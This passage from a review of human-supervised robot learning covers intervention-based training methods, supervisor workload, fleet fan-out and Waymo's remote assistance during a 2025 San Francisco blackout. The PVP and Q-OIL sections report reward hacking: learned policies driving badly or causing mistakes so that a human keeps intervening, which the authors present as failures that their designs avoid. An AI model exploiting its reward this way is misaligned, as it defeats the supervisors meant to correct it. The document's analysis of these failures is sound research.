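The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance check limits how much harm each can do. As T grows, the algorithm tightens the distance limit and the number of mistakes rises, but the harm from each falls faster. The total harm therefore approaches zero, in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) apart from a logarithmic factor. The proof also shows that the distance check doesn't trigger too many requests, by bounding how many answers the learner needs to cover the range of inputs.

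*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to settings where actions change what happens next. The earlier model compares learner and mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't penalise a learner for getting into situations that the mentor would have avoided. The new one compares complete runs from the same starting point and also counts ordinary rewards. The proof splits the harm into two parts, one from choosing worse actions and one from having reached worse situations, and uses the catastrophe result to limit both. The average loss per step and the question rate both approach zero. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had proved a similar result for a finite number of possible environments, each with finitely many situations. The newer proof allows infinitely many situations, which is more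 realistic because a robot hardly ever sees exactly the same scene twice.

### What a vanishing question rate means

The question rate can approach zero while the number of questions keeps growing. For illustration, a learner on a square-root schedule asks 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so its rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. In the proven results, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one, so the question rate falls much more slowly. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the rates fall but doesn't predict the number of questions.

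| Schedule | Questions in 10,000 steps | Questions in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (illustration) | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 2024 rate, n = 1 | 2,200 (22%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| 2025 rate, n = 1 | 1,000 (10%) | 32,000 (3%) |
| 2024 rate, n = 10 | 8,000 (80%) | 720,000 (72%) |
| 2025 rate, n = 10 | 6,600 (66%) | 534,000 (53%) |

Ten numbers are very few for describing what a robot's camera sees. The rates are high because the learner starts with no data and needs answers that cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded demonstrations would help considerably, and they say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. For now, the theorems show that a system can learn safely and still become self-sufficient, but they don't give designers a usable estimate of how many requests to plan for.

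### What the theorems assume about the supervisor

The mentor has to be available at every step, and the learner has to be able to wait for the answer. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, doubt that every system can have its own supervisor as the number of systems grows. They study a learner that has no mentor but can always do nothing without incurring a loss. It starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and acts only when the situation is familiar enough and earlier results don't show that acting is harmful. Its average loss approaches zero if the situations keep coming from the same distribution. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no learner can achieve this, because it can't find out whether acting is safe without risking catastrophe. The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is reasonable for a robot arm at a table but not for a car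 in fast traffic.

The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in one run out of ten, a learner with almost no regret does so nearly as often. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application for which no mentor is almost always safe. The guarantees also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, so the hundred-thousandth answer is as good as the first, whereas people answer less well when they are tired. Because the mentor doesn't watch between questions, the learner must measure perfectly how unfamiliar each situation is, and practical triggers can't do that.

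Assuming a fixed mentor policy also means assuming that what the supervisor wants doesn't change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent which never asks before acting, and never uses feedback afterwards, behaves the same whether or not its user's preferences have changed. A learner gets closer to this condition as its question rate approaches zero. The obvious remedy is a minimum rate of random questions, like those in ASkDAgger, but then the question rate no longer approaches zero. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and asks about one in a thousand at random. The supervisor gets a question every 100 seconds on average. If a change in preferences affects a tenth of the robot's decisions, the robot takes about 17 minutes on average to ask about one of them.

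## Learning more from each correction

An intervention provides information beyond the action the supervisor takes. Its timing suggests that the robot had just made a mistake, and every step without an intervention suggests that the supervisor saw nothing wrong. HG-DAgger only copies the supervisor's actions, so it uses neither clue. Newer methods use more of this information so that a policy can improve with fewer interventions. Their success depends on why people step in and how good their corrections are, but researchers have mostly relied on assumptions about both.

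### How people intervene

*Q-OIL* reports how eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm. Each person supervised its training on three pick-and-place or assembly tasks. The 24 sessions produced about 200,000 time steps, and the person was in control for about 40,000 of them. For comparison, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task by reinforcement learning. They also estimated the value of every situation, which is higher the sooner the reference policy would finish the task from there.

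Simulated supervisors often step in when the robot's current action is much worse than the best one. The eight participants didn't follow that rule. Measured against the reference policy's choice, the robot's action was about as good when they took over as when they didn't. But the value had levelled off or fallen in the steps before they took over. People therefore seem to tolerate isolated bad actions and step in when the robot stops making progress. Slow reactions could produce a similar pattern, since someone who takes half a second to respond to a bad action takes over during a later, harmless one.

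The corrections were often poor. The study scores an action by dividing the number of steps needed to finish the task after that action by the number needed after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1 and higher scores are worse. Recorded demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16. About 83% of the corrections made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% left the robot further from finishing than before. Still, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

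These scores may be somewhat unfair to people. Someone may grasp an object from the left when the reference policy has learned to grasp it from the right, and an estimate based on that policy can rate a sound plan as a detour. Such differences still matter for learning, because a policy that copies the corrections can end up mixing two incompatible strategies.

The study turns its finding about progress into a model of when people intervene:

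probability of intervening = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

V is the value of a situation, and the model looks at how much V has changed over the last k steps. If the change is below a threshold δ, the probability of intervention is α. Otherwise it is β. The settings that fitted the participants best were k = 9 and δ = −0.158, with α at about 0.6 and β lower. Suppose V was 0.60 nine steps ago. If it is now 0.40, the change is −0.20, which is below δ, so the probability of intervention is about 0.6. If it is now 0.55, the change is only −0.05, so the lower probability applies. Because δ is negative, the fitted model makes intervention more likely after a large enough drop in V than when V stays the same.

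On held-out data, the model identified 61% of the interventions, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened. For a rule based on single actions, these figures were 45% and 11%, and for random guessing at the true intervention rate, both were 8%. Progress therefore predicts when a person will step in better than single actions do, but not reliably.

### What to infer from an intervention

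Suppose a robot car is driving straight towards a parked van, and the supervisor takes over and steers left. HG-DAgger trains the car to copy the supervisor's steering in that situation, even if the steering was clumsy.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) reason that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well, so their system learns from the timing of interventions instead. It gives a reward of −1 to the last step before each intervention and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the supervisor seldom interrupts. The car learns to avoid heading for the van, however bad the swerve was.

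In a simulated walking task called Hopper, the supervisor's own policy scored 15 on a scale where a good expert scores 100. HG-DAgger reached 25 and RLIF reached 108. But although this supervisor acted badly, it was good at judging when to intervene, because it used a separate value function that could be much better than its policy. When Luo and colleagues made that judgement less accurate, RLIF's policies got worse. With randomly timed interventions, RLIF's Hopper score fell to 75 on average and varied widely. On a task in which a robot hand rotates a pen, RLIF's score with the weakest supervisor fell from 64 to 28.

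They also had an experienced person supervise a real robot arm, which learned within 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time. A person's timing can therefore be informative enough for a robot to learn from, at least when failure is easy to see.

The alternative of rewarding the supervisor's actions backfires. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) gave +1 to every step under human control, and the policy learned nothing useful because it could collect the most reward by driving so badly that the person never gave back control. They couldn't balance this with −1 for the action that the person overrode, because reinforcement learning requires the situation that an action leads to, and the car never carried that action out.

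Their method, PVP, sets the values of actions directly. Q(s, a) estimates how good action a is in situation s. Training pushes it towards +1 for the supervisor's action, a_h, and towards −1 for the overridden action, a_n, by minimising this loss:

J_PV = average of [Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²

A second term, identical to AIM's J_TD, spreads these values to situations where nobody intervened, although AIM gives the values opposite signs. PVP's policy then chooses the action with the highest Q.

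In the MetaDrive driving simulator, people controlled 14,600 of 40,000 training steps under PVP, and the policy then completed 86% of its test drives alone. Under HG-DAgger, they controlled 39,000 of 51,000 steps, and the policy completed 4.5% of its drives. Without the term that spreads values, PVP completed 22%. Because human time was limited, Peng and colleagues ran the methods with human supervisors only a few times, and they don't report how much HG-DAgger's results varied between runs. Even so, the gap between PVP and HG-DAgger is too large to be mostly luck.

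Five students also rated how relaxed they felt while training the car, with 5 as the best score. PVP scored 4.7 and HG-DAgger 3.2. This is partly because PVP's policy always takes the action it rates highest, whereas many reinforcement learning methods add randomness to explore. The students found a randomly jittering car exhausting to monitor and hard to correct.

These experiments took place in simulators, but *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes real mobile robots that learned from camera images in as little as 15 minutes, also without a reward function.

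### Extending a correction into the future

A supervisor who intervenes early keeps the robot safe, but the training data then lack examples from the dangerous situations it would have reached. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predictions. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

1. Once a second, the system predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its current action.
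2. It draws this path on the supervisor's screen.
3. If the path leads into the van, the supervisor takes over and steers left.
4. The system records that the supervisor prefers steering left to driving straight, both in the current situation and in the next L predicted ones.
5. Training makes the preferred action more probable than the rejected one in all these situations. It also copies the corrections themselves, as HG-DAgger does.

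Each correction therefore gives L + 1 comparisons. If L is too small, the comparisons don't cover enough of the danger, and if it is too large, they include positions where steering left is no longer correct, perhaps because the car would leave the road. In the driving task, L = 4 gave the best results.

After 10,000 steps (about 12 minutes) with human supervisors, PPL's policy completed 76% of its test drives and PVP's completed 46%. People controlled 2,900 of the steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP. The path on the screen may have helped the supervisors as well as the learning, but it can't fully explain the difference, because removing the preferences in a test with a simulated supervisor cut PPL's success rate from 81% to 42%. The step counts don't include the effort of checking a new path every second.

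How much work PPL saves depends heavily on the task. In simulations of a robot arm wiping a table, PPL needed about 200 supervisor steps and PVP needed 2,300. For putting a metal ring over a peg, PPL needed 48,000 and PVP needed 49,000, although PPL's policy was more successful. PPL also assumes that the supervisor always knows and performs the best correction, which the participants in *Q-OIL* often failed to do.

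### Learning from the absence of interventions

*MILE* (2025) also learns from the steps at which nobody intervened, by modelling how a person decides whether to step in. PVP does something simpler and treats those steps as acceptable to the supervisor. Both approaches can reduce the number of corrections a policy needs, but they rely on the supervisor's attention. Peng and colleagues say that their method assumes an attentive person throughout training, and their analysis shows how much depends on it:

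share of undesirable actions ≤ m + e × i

Here m is the share of steps at which the robot makes a mistake and the supervisor lets it through, e is the supervisor's error rate while in control, and i is the share of steps under human control. If m is 1%, e is 2% and i is 40%, the limit is 1.8%. If the supervisor then stops intervening, the limit falls only to 1%, because the missed mistakes remain. A supervisor who gets tired and lets through 3% raises the limit to at least 3%. The missed mistakes also enter the training data labeled as acceptable, so fatigue can damage the policy even after the session ends.

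### Q-OIL's bonus and its two critics

*Q-OIL* treats a correction as a suggestion about where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the reward for every step a human controls, so that the policy tries similar actions and learns whether they help. Unlike the methods above, it also needs a reward for finishing the task, so someone or something has to detect success.

A bonus for human control looks like the reward that failed for Peng and colleagues. Q-OIL avoids the problem by using two critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward will follow an action:

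- The task critic learns only from the reward for finishing the task.
- The optimistic critic also counts the bonus for the current step, but takes the value of everything that follows from the task critic.

In symbols, the optimistic critic's training target is:

target = r + b + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, and the last term is the task critic's value for the next step, discounted by γ. b is 0 on steps that the robot controls. The policy is trained to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly and, more weakly, to copy the corrections.

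Suppose γ is 0.99, b is 0.1 and finishing the task earns a reward of 1. The robot knocks an object out of reach, and the supervisor takes over for 20 steps. A single critic would add up the bonuses for those steps, which come to about 1.82 after discounting, and pass this value back to the step before the intervention. It would then value knocking the object away at about 1.80, more than finishing the task, so the robot would learn to make mistakes that lead the supervisor to intervene. With two critics, each bonus of 0.1 counts only for its own corrected step, so none of it is credited to the mistake.

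The same happened in a simple test where a program had to find its way across a 20-by-20 grid. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the program had visited, and the program got stuck. In the simulated arm tasks, a larger bonus made the single-critic version worse, while the two-critic version gave stable results for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. PVP's second term can also pass high values back to the steps before an intervention, but PVP performed much better with that term than without it.

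Training draws its examples at random from everything recorded so far, including old interventions. The bonus is therefore supposed to lose influence as interventions become rare, but it doesn't disappear. On one real task, people controlled 10.7% of the training steps, so about a tenth of the online examples still carried the bonus at the end.

### How much work Q-OIL saved

Four people took part in the simulated comparison of six methods on two tasks, over 48 sessions. Q-OIL achieved the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger learned something but copied poor corrections too closely. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 steps allowed for one task or the 12,000 allowed for the other, so it did not repeat the good results it had achieved with simulated supervisors. It might have done better in longer sessions.

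One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. The paper reports success rates 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. These figures could partly reflect that one supervisor's habits.

The clearest test of the bonus was on a two-armed robot, because it compared Q-OIL with the same method with the bonus set to zero. Both started from a large policy already trained on demonstrations.

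| Task | Method | Full task completed | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Q-OIL | 50% of 30 attempts | 18.1% |
| | No bonus | 0% of 30 attempts | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Q-OIL | 70% of 10 attempts | 10.7% |
| | No bonus | 30% of 10 attempts | 23.8% |

On the backpack task, the number of interventions fell from 36 to 17, but the share of steps under human control fell by only about a quarter, so interventions were longer on average. Under the burden formula, a few long interventions are less of a burden than many short ones if switching takes time. The difference in success on that task is too large to be due to chance in the 30 attempts, but each policy seems to have come from a single training session. Ten attempts at pouring are too few to be sure of a difference.

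### Ratings and comparisons

To correct a robot, a supervisor has to take the controls and know what to do with them, but other kinds of feedback require less. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers in which people taught machines through demonstrations, corrections, ratings, comparisons and language. It argues that training should combine more of these forms, because choosing between two outputs, the usual method, lets people express very little. A thumbs-down is even quicker, but it doesn't identify what was wrong or what would have been better.

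A system can request ratings or wait for people to volunteer them. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a virtual-reality workshop. The 44 participants sorted crates while a robot carried crates back and forth. They rated whether the robot kept enough distance from people and other robots. For 21 participants, a rating request appeared after every third crate the robot took away. The other 23 could open the rating window whenever they liked.

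People gave more ratings when asked, an average of 9.2 each compared with 5.2 when they volunteered them. The questionnaires showed no clear difference in workload, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. But 93% of the requested ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones, and the volunteered ratings matched how safe people said they had felt much more closely. A person who volunteers a rating can do so right after the robot comes too close, whereas a request may arrive when everything looks fine.

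The requests also appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. The robot did not learn from any of the ratings, so the experiment can't show which kind would train it better. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people who gave no ratings, but a system that depends on volunteers would have to cope with such people.

Comparisons are the standard form of feedback for language models. A rater sees two answers and picks the better one, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model trains on those predictions. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that when labels are scarce, choosing pairs at random wastes some of the labels on redundant comparisons.

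Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reduced labelling much further in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They update the reward model and the language model as people's choices come in, and use the reward model's uncertainty to select comparisons that should be informative. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched a standard one that used 200,000. They extrapolate a thousandfold reduction with a million labels. They also changed how the language model trains, so the choice of comparisons may account for only part of the gain.

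A common strategy is to show raters pairs for which the reward model's prediction is close to 50:50, because these can be the most informative for the model, but people may find the same pairs hard to tell apart. *DAPPER* (2025) points out that a pair people can't tell apart yields no label. It therefore estimates which pairs of robot movements people can distinguish and favours those. Counting only labels would miss this problem, because a rater can spend a long time on a comparison without producing one.

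### When simulated supervisors mislead

Researchers can run thousands of trials with a simulated supervisor, but the results are useful only if the methods that work best with it also work best with people. *Q-OIL* tested this by ranking six methods by final success rate in sessions with four people, then repeating the comparison with three simulated supervisors. The supervisor based on progress reproduced the human ranking exactly. The one that reacted to single bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it was with people, and the one that intervened at random times favoured a method that simply adds corrections to the data for reinforcement learning. A researcher who relied on either of the last two could have chosen the wrong method to develop.

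A perfect match is limited evidence because it covers only six methods, two of them versions of Q-OIL, on two tasks. The progress-based supervisor also requires a value function from a policy that has already learned the task, so it is hard to build for a task that no policy has mastered. But the finding casts doubt on results such as AIM's, which relied on a simulated supervisor that, unlike the eight participants, reacted to single actions.

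The quality of the corrections matters too. In *Q-OIL*, most methods learned well when the simulated supervisor made perfect corrections, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead grew as the corrections got worse. Experiments with a flawless simulated supervisor can therefore hide the differences between methods that matter most when people make the corrections.

The driving experiments by Cai and colleagues show another way simulations can mislead. The researchers tested the same methods in MetaDrive with human supervisors and with a neural network as the supervisor. The table gives the results after 10,000 training steps. IWR, HACO and EIL are other human-gated methods.

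| Method | Success, people | Success, simulated | Supervisor's steps, people | Supervisor's steps, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 0.76 | 0.81 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| PVP | 0.46 | 0.56 | 4,900 | 2,500 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.45 | 0.49 | 3,200 | 2,900 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.36 | 0.41 | 3,800 | 3,200 |
| IWR | 0.23 | 0.33 | 5,200 | 2,700 |
| HACO | 0.11 | 0.36 | 6,300 | 2,600 |
| EIL | 0.01 | 0.11 | 6,900 | 3,900 |

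The methods ranked almost the same by success with the simulated supervisor as with people; only IWR and HACO swapped places. This may be because the simulated supervisor stepped in when the predicted path led to a crash or the car was too slow, which resembles judging progress. But people had to do much more work than the simulated supervisor under the human-gated methods, controlling 1.6 to 2.4 times as many steps. Under the system-gated ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, they controlled only 1.1 to 1.2 times as many. As a result, PVP required less work from the supervisor than ThriftyDAgger in simulation, but about 50% more with people.

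Simulated raters have a similar weakness. They usually choose whichever of two clips has the higher score on the task, but people may use other criteria. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's score shown above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower score, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy.

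## One supervisor for many machines

A robot that learns more from each correction needs its supervisor less often. The time this saves is most useful if the same person can then supervise more robots.

### How many robots one person can handle

Researchers in human-robot interaction call this number fan-out, a term that Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, trace to a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood. The usual estimate is:

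fan-out = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time it needs when attended) + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. The fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The supervisor can spend a minute on each of ten robots and return to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

This schedule leaves the supervisor no free time, and it works only if every robot needs help exactly when its turn comes. In practice, some requests arrive together and others arrive after a lull. The table shows the results of a standard queueing calculation in which both times are random, with exponential distributions, and the average time alone is still nine minutes.

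| Supervisors | Robots | Average minutes per visit | Average wait for help | Supervisors' idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 minutes | 52% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.0 minutes | 17% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 5.2 minutes | 4% |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.6 minutes | 6% |

With ten robots, each one waits twice as long for help as the help takes, even though the supervisor is idle a sixth of the time. The third row adds half a minute for reorientation, which lowers the fan-out to 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 7. If the supervisor keeps all ten robots, they wait more than five minutes on average.

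In the last row, ten people can each help any of a hundred robots, and the robots wait less than a third as long as they would if each person supervised a separate group of ten. This advantage depends on the robots failing independently. If all hundred stop at the same moment, the last ones wait nine minutes under either arrangement.

The formula also assumes that the robot calls for help when it needs it. A robot that fails without detecting the failure appears to work alone for longer, which raises its calculated fan-out.

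### How Fleet-DAgger assigns people to robots

Hoque and colleagues study fleets with far more robots than supervisors. The robots do the same task in separate workspaces and share one policy, so they all learn from a correction to any one. A supervisor can help only one robot at a time, either by steering it remotely or by doing a hard reset, which means physically restoring a robot that can't continue, such as one that has fallen over.

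At every time step, Fleet-DAgger assigns supervisors as follows:

1. The program gives each robot a priority score, based on its situation and the current policy.
2. Anyone who is already helping a robot stays for a set minimum time, and then for as long as that robot's priority remains high.
3. Each free supervisor goes to the unattended robot with the highest score.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

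Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods that differ in how they compute the score. Hoque and colleagues recommend a version called C.U.R., short for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It prioritizes robots that need a hard reset, then robots whose ensemble of networks outputs differing actions, then robots that are likely to fail soon. At the start of training, it leaves failed robots where they are. A poor policy would soon fail again after a reset, so the supervisors' time is better spent on teaching.

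To compare methods, Hoque and colleagues introduce return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

M is the number of supervisors and N the number of robots. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. Suppose 10 supervisors help 100 robots for 20,000 steps, and the robots complete 500 tasks. The return is 0.1 × 500 ÷ 201, or about 0.25. If the robots complete the same 500 tasks with only 10,000 steps of help, the return is about 0.50.

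The measure counts steering and resets but not watching or switching. It also favours large teams, since doubling the number of supervisors doubles the score if the completed tasks and the total human time stay the same.

### A hundred simulated robots and four real ones

The main experiment had 100 simulated robots and 10 simulated supervisors, which were fully trained policies. In separate runs, the robots learned to walk on two legs, to walk on four legs, and to turn a cube in a robotic hand. Hoque and colleagues compared C.U.R. with four alternatives:

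- In the Constraint baseline, supervisors only reset failed robots, and the policy learns nothing new. It starts with extra demonstrations to make up for this.
- Random gives robots random scores, with a threshold that keeps total human time about the same as under C.U.R.
- Fleet-EnsembleDAgger ranks robots by uncertainty and then attends to failed ones.
- Fleet-ThriftyDAgger combines uncertainty with the estimated chance of not finishing the task. Hoque and colleagues could test it only on the cube task.

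Over 10,000 steps, C.U.R. completed the most tasks and had the highest return on human effort in all three settings. In the most favourable comparison, its return was 8.8 times that of the alternative.

The difference was much smaller when the researchers ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps with resets but no steering. The table gives the number of tasks the 100 robots completed.

| Method | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Turning a cube |
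|---|---|---|---|
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | – | – | 4,296 |
| Constraint | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| The simulated supervisor itself | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random assignment produced a policy almost as good as C.U.R.'s for walking on two legs, and a better one for turning a cube. Most of what the robots learned on those tasks therefore came from receiving corrections, regardless of how the supervisor's help was assigned. The priority score was more useful for raising the fleet's output during training, which it did by keeping failed robots from standing idle.

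Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. The robots failed faster than a single supervisor could reset them, which left hardly any time for teaching. On the walking tasks, supervisors beyond the first 25 added almost nothing.

Two of the researchers then supervised four real robot arms, which pushed small cubes to target positions. One set of arms was half a mile from the other, and the researchers steered them over the internet. C.U.R. again performed best, but only by a small margin. Failures were harder to predict from camera images than from a simulator's exact measurements. People also chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the networks disagreed even when the robot needed no help.

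The physical test had two robots per person, so it provides little evidence about supervising ten. The simulations had ten robots per person, but their supervisors understood each robot's situation perfectly and switched between robots instantly. The best minimum length for an intervention was five steps, and raising it to 20 lowered the return on human effort. The best minimum would presumably be longer for real people, who lose time at every switch.

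### When supervisors solve a task differently

Fleet-DAgger treats all supervisors as identical, but ten people are unlikely to steer a robot in the same way. If half of them steer above an obstacle and half steer below it, a network that outputs a single action tends to learn the average, which leads straight into the obstacle.

*IIFL* (Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning; Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an energy-based model. The model takes a situation and a possible action and outputs a number, the energy, which is lower for more suitable actions. "Above" and "below" can both have low energy while "straight ahead" has high energy. The robot searches for an action with low energy.

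With two good routes, ordinary ensemble disagreement would again raise false alarms. Datta and colleagues therefore train two energy-based models, E₁ and E₂, and compare their ratings of all the actions:

uncertainty = average of (E₂ − E₁) over actions that model 1 favours + average of (E₁ − E₂) over actions that model 2 favours

If both models assign "above" and "below" an energy of 0, the uncertainty is 0, even if the models pick different routes. In an unfamiliar situation, model 1 might assign the routes energies of 0 and 2 while model 2 assigns them 2 and 0. Each model then favours the route that the other rates poorly, and the uncertainty is about 3.0.

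In a simulated cube-stacking task, each of four groups of simulated supervisors grasped the cube by a different side. The fleet completed an average of 26.7 tasks with IIFL and 7.0 with Fleet-EnsembleDAgger. The researchers then compared the two methods on four real arms with two human supervisors, adding an obstacle to the cube-pushing task. When both routes around it were equally long, one person always went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The arms reached the target 36.3 times per trial with IIFL and 7.0 times with Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, and the return on human effort was 0.71 with IIFL, compared with 0.13.

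An energy-based model that learned only from demonstrations reached the target 20.3 times, so a good part of the gain came from the type of model. IIFL also needed 37 hard resets per trial, so somebody had to put a cube back about as often as a robot succeeded. Choosing an action took 82 times as much computation as with an ordinary network.

### Two specialists for twelve robots

Resets are a large part of the work in these experiments, and they require someone on site. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve real robots and divide the work by skill.

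The teleoperator sits at a virtual-reality interface and only steers robots out of trouble. Learning to do this smoothly and consistently can take weeks or months. The floor operator walks among the robots, resets their workspaces and watches for failures, pressing a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs the teleoperator. The floor operator also learns where the policy tends to fail and sets up those scenes so that the corrections cover them.

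A vision-language model also predicts when a takeover is needed. It learns from the floor operator's key presses, with camera images from those moments labeled "takeover needed" and images from normal running labeled "not needed". As with PVP, failures that the floor operator overlooks can end up among the normal examples. When either the model or the floor operator signals that a takeover is needed, the robot stops its planned actions, and the teleoperator receives a notification and the robot's camera view.

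A second model, VLAC-CUT, cuts up the recordings of robots working alone. It keeps the parts in which the robot made progress or recovered from a mistake, and discards idle periods and the actions that led to mistakes. A policy trained on the uncut recordings would learn to make mistakes and recover from them instead of doing the task directly.

Zhai and colleagues tested the system on four laboratory tasks, with one round of training for the stirrer and two for the others.

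| Task | Successes per hour, before → after | Success rate, before → after | Human rescues used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a beaker in a refrigerator | 10 → 42 | 20% → 80% | 443 |
| Loading a microplate reader | 13 → 42 | 30% → 90% | 302 |
| Moving four test tubes | 14 → 37 | 35% → 95% | 652 |
| Placing a beaker on a stirrer | 66 → 112 | 55% → 90% | 230 |

With the same number of human rescues, training raised the success rate 2.2 times as much, on average, when it included the selected recordings.

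The hourly figures, however, measure the policy, not the staffed fleet. They equal the success rate times the number of attempts one robot could make in an hour without a pause, so they leave out time spent waiting for resets and help. Zhai and colleagues argue that separate roles reduce mental workload and switching, but all their training comparisons used the same two operators and twelve robots, so the comparisons can't show whether two generalists would have done worse or whether six robots per person is near the limit. The floor operator also has to watch the whole fleet, which is demanding, although the resets make it less monotonous.

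### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis operate with far fewer people per machine. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging. If every car were on the road, each could use at most 1.4 minutes of an assistant's time per hour on average.

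The ratio can be this high because the assistants don't drive or continuously monitor the cars. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it requests advice from an assistant, which it can reject. Some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo said this had happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

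Practice varies between companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven operators of driverless vehicles, states that Tesla lets its assistants drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks and can take time off for fatigue.

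A car that can reject advice may still act on a bad answer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after an assistant gave the car incorrect information.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how close an assistant with 43 vehicles is to being overloaded on an ordinary day.

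### When many machines need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the reply.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were out by noon that day, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

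Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Not all of the stops were at dark lights, and some had ordinary causes such as congestion. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the fire that had caused the power failure. (SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area.)

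The total amount of work was probably modest. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If a car had asked for confirmation at every one, and each answer had taken half a minute, that would have been about 58 hours of work, enough to occupy ten assistants for the six hours before the service stopped. The roughly 70 assistants worldwide might have managed this even with most of them busy with other cities if the requests had come evenly, but they came in a surge.

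A surge like this also makes itself worse, because a car that waits for an answer holds up the traffic behind it, which can include other driverless cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes photographs from that evening in which some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult when the system handles each car's request separately.

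Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

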